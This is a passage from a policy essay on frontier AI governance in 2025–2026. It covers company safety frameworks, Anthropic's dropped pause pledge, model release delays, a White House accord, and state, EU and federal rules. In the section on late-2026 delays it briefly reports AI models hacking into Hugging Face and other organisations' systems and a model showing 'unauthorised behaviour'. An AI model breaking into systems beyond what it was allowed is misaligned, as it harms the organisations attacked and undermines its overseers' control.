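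OpenAI's framework prioritizes testing for three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Coggins and colleagues found that it requests these tests but does not require them. The chief executive appoints the internal safety group's members, controls its resources, and can reject its advice or decide without it. The framework also makes it easier for OpenAI to release a dangerous model if a competitor has already released one.

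Some of this criticism is weaker than it looks. Many of the 21 categories with lower priority, such as unequal performance across groups of users, don't belong in a policy about harms that could kill thousands of people. Coggins and colleagues also say that Sam Altman, the chief executive, co-leads the board committee that oversees these decisions, but OpenAI had announced in September 2024 that he was leaving the committee and that an outside academic would chair it. Hardly any voluntary policy could pass a test of what it requires, because the company that wrote it can always withdraw it. The finding about the chief executive's powers is more useful, because it identifies the person whose judgment the framework depends on.

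### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had promised more than most developers. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic would pause development if a model was about to reach the next level before the safeguards for that level were ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

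In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help a novice make a biological weapon, so under its policy it applied the ASL-3 safeguards, which included filters and tighter security. But in the 2023 version of the policy, Anthropic had also promised to define ASL-4 by the time a model reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not fully done so. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. The company later added that its current policy set capability thresholds for ASL-4, but that policy did not include the detailed warning-sign tests promised in the original.

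On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the results were. Anthropic had also hoped that dangerous capabilities would prompt governments to act, but the American government had moved towards promoting growth.

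The company's other reason was that one firm alone might be unable to provide the safeguards for the highest levels. It cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) also argues that if careful developers paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

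The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It replaces some firm commitments with public goals, on which the company grades itself. Anthropic must also publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and in some cases outside experts must review it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by July 8.

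Critics replied that this gave up the most useful part. Chris Painter of METR told Time magazine that without fixed thresholds, the danger might rise gradually, with no single moment to set off an alarm. Obsolete had already asked in 2025 what a commitment means if a company can walk it back without public scrutiny. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the whole strategy of staying at the front of a race to set a good example, because it also encourages others to race.

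Anthropic's statement supports both sides. The company credits its old policy with pushing it to develop better filters, and says it could apply the ASL-3 safeguards "at reasonable costs". It dropped the pledge before reaching levels where keeping it might have been much harder. The pledge therefore seems to have brought forward affordable safeguards, but it never visibly stopped a model. The ambiguity of the tests was a good reason to rewrite the thresholds but a weaker reason to give up pausing, since a pause is most useful when a company can't tell how dangerous its model is. The argument about competitors is stronger, because in the race models a lab that slows down alone gives up a lot for a limited gain in safety. But that argument was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise without a condition about competitors.

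### Two delays in late 2026

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it on September 28. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so the decision probably delayed the company's release by a month or two.

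OpenAI also had commercial reasons to be careful. Customers do not want a model that exceeds its instructions, and in July the company had admitted that one of its models had hacked into another AI firm, Hugging Face. By mid-September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had disclosed that their models had also broken into other organisations' systems. Much of the harm from another such incident would have fallen on OpenAI, the company that could prevent it.

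Anthropic's delay came earlier in a model's development. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", rather than to respond to an incident, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

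Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It also postponed the general release of some advanced models. According to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, the company would try waiting 14 days before using a newly trained model to help build more powerful ones.

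Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but it is modest compared with the speed of progress. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all progress had stopped for six weeks, a year at that speed would still bring about 1.8 times as much improvement as the year before, and smaller research projects in fact continued.

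The delay weakens Anthropic's earlier argument that waiting would be too damaging for a single company. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. One day's rise doesn't prove that investors liked the delay, but they evidently didn't punish the company for it. Anthropic also had reasons to show that slowing down was possible, because public pressure was unusually high after the hacking incidents and the company wanted Congress to pass a law.

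Both companies gave something up, which is better evidence of restraint than a published policy. But each also decided for itself what counted as safe enough. Amodei said that Anthropic would extend its delay if it was not satisfied by January, but no outsider could require it to. Neither company's decision bound its competitors.

### The White House accord

The day after OpenAI shelved its model, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they agreed to four layers of checks:

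| Layer | Task |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems |
| An internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems |
| An outside auditor or evaluator | Assess the controls independently |
| An independent committee of the board | Receive reports from the others and make sure problems get fixed |

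The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) notes that it has no penalties, and does not say who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply.

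The accord goes further than the 2023 promises in one way, by giving an outsider a regular part in checking the controls. But if each company hires its own auditor, the auditor will depend for work on the company it checks, as the steamboat inspectors of 1838 did. The accord also doesn't require anyone to publish the audits or hold back a model that does badly in one. In Gan's model, audits without a limit on speed reduce the danger but leave the labs racing.

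### Three laws

Laws in California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and the European Union now address some of the same issues. All three use the number of calculations in a model's training as a rough measure of how capable the model might be.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
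| **Covers** | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties start at $500 million in annual revenue | Large developers, with the same thresholds | General-purpose models on the EU market; the strictest duties normally start at 10²⁵ operations |
| **Main duties** | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | Publish a framework and follow it; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Test models, assess and reduce severe risks, protect the model from theft, report serious incidents |
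| **Who checks** | The state emergency office receives reports, and the attorney general can sue | A new office in the state's financial regulator, and the attorney general | The European Commission's AI Office |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Requires a safeguard?** | Only what the company's own framework promises | Only what the company's own framework promises | Yes, but in general terms |

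The two state laws make voluntary frameworks partly binding, because a large developer breaks the law if it publishes a safeguard in its framework and then ignores it. But developers still write their own frameworks, and SB 53 lets them weaken a framework if they publish the new version and explain the change. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. It addresses these laws partly through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so a court may not be able to enforce its most ambitious promises.

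The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

The European law is the only one of the three that directly requires developers to reduce the risk. It works like a performance standard, except that it doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. A code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply. The developer writes a framework, decides in advance what level of risk it will accept, and sends the AI Office a safety report when it puts a model on the market. In many cases it must also bring in outside testers. Signing the code is optional, but a developer that doesn't sign must show that it meets the law in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed, xAI signed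 only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

California's maximum fine is far smaller than Europe's. NDTV Profit reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's revenue was approaching $70 billion a year. A company of that size takes in the amount of California's maximum fine in about eight minutes, while the European maximum equals 11 days of its worldwide revenue. If a six-week safety delay cost a developer a tenth of its revenue for that period, it would lose about four days' revenue. The expected European fine would outweigh that loss only if the developer saw at least a 38 percent chance of paying the maximum. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, which could cost far more. It gained these powers only in August 2026, so its willingness to use them is unproven.

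### American power without a published rule

The federal government has no law like these, but in 2026 it showed that it could take a model off the market. An executive order in June called for companies to voluntarily give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and stated that no licence was required. On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) concluded that this amounted to licensing in practice.

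Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that officials met the leading companies at the White House in early August to clear up the confusion, but did not publish the resulting rules. The Information found in November that the administration was still refusing to release details.

These powers work faster than any fine. But a company that doesn't know what officials will object to can't prepare the right safeguard, and the public can't tell whether officials held back a model because it was dangerous or for some other reason. Whichever government is in office could also stop using these powers without changing a law.

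### Attempts to override state law

The same administration has tried to limit what states can require. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), none of the main federal attempts since then has been a statute, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act still stand.

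The pressure has affected other states. Colorado replaced a broader AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. A Utah bill would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. It passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

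The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its original text would have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. On November 19 Lori Trahan, its Democratic sponsor, outlined a version that would leave stricter state laws in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her Republican co-sponsor had not yet agreed to her changes. Democrats will control both chambers from January, with about 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House but not to override a veto, which takes two-thirds of each chamber.

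Companies want one national rule because differing state laws are expensive to follow. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued in December that the cost falls most heavily on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His group estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that nearly all of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption that the group assumed. The argument is weaker still for frontier safety, because the California and New York laws are so similar that one framework could probably satisfy both.

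Amodei wants Congress to require more than disclosure. Under his proposal, government agencies or testers they license would examine frontier models, and regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model whose risks were unacceptable. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successors. He wants states to remain free to go further in most areas, and injured people to keep their right to sue a company even if it obeyed the rules. Mowshowitz, otherwise a critic, agrees on both points.

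### Who gains from the rules, and whom they miss

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of seeking regulatory capture by spreading fear. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought the company's leaders sincerely believed in the danger. But even a sincere company can benefit from a rule that burdens its rivals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the AI race when it proposed that everyone slow down.

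The existing laws place little burden on small firms. Most of SB 53 doesn't apply to a start-up with less than $500 million in revenue, and the main duties would cost a large company little. The concern about small firms applies better to the unpublished federal arrangement. A large company can send its executives to the White House to learn what officials want, while smaller labs complained to Nolan that they weren't being kept informed. Mandatory outside testing of every frontier model could also be a real obstacle to new competitors, unless the government paid for it.

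Rules could also lock in immature methods. Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, argued in 2024 that the main risks were so poorly understood that early regulation could be badly designed. He wanted companies to publish rough commitments, try them and keep improving them. Anthropic's trouble with its own thresholds supports his argument, because a law that had copied the 2023 version would have required regulators to enforce a threshold that the company's scientists could not locate. SB 53 avoids this problem by letting each developer choose and revise its methods, but that also allows a developer to remove a safeguard. A legislature could reduce some of that risk by letting developers change their methods freely while requiring an outside body to approve any change that weakens protection.

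Laws are harder to enforce against foreign developers and those that publish their models' weights. The European law applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, and publishing the weights does not exempt a developer from the strictest duties. But a regulator that orders a company to withdraw an open-weight model can't recall the copies people have downloaded. American states would also struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in the country. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Rules that bind only the leading companies would therefore cover the most dangerous models first, but they might protect people from any particular capability for only about six to twelve months.

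### Permission to slow down together

Antitrust law is an obstacle for companies that want to slow down together. It forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and an agreement to delay new models could look like such a limit. Amodei has asked for a narrow exemption so that companies can coordinate on safety, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

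Earlier in 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, got an antitrust exemption into the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). It would cover sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. Congress was still negotiating the bill at the start of December.

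Antitrust officials doubt that companies need an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, said that the request "sure sounds like moat digging", an attempt to keep out challengers. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it a ruse. Even OpenAI said in September that its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, then several weeks old, required no exemption (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*).

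Much of this disagreement comes from treating sharing security information and coordinating development as the same kind of cooperation. Competitors can probably already share warnings about a jailbreak or a stolen model, since the two federal antitrust agencies said in 2014 that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that this guidance does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors that question in November and invited them to argue either side.

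The Banks–Schiff proposal, as reported, covers information sharing but not agreements on speed. It would therefore do little about the race, where a common pace matters most in the models. A broader exemption could help, but it would also let the largest companies decide together when customers get better products, and the agreed pace might suit them better than a smaller rival. The Justice Department can already review a planned agreement and tell the companies whether it would challenge it. Congress could also set the pace by law, so that the companies would not need an agreement.
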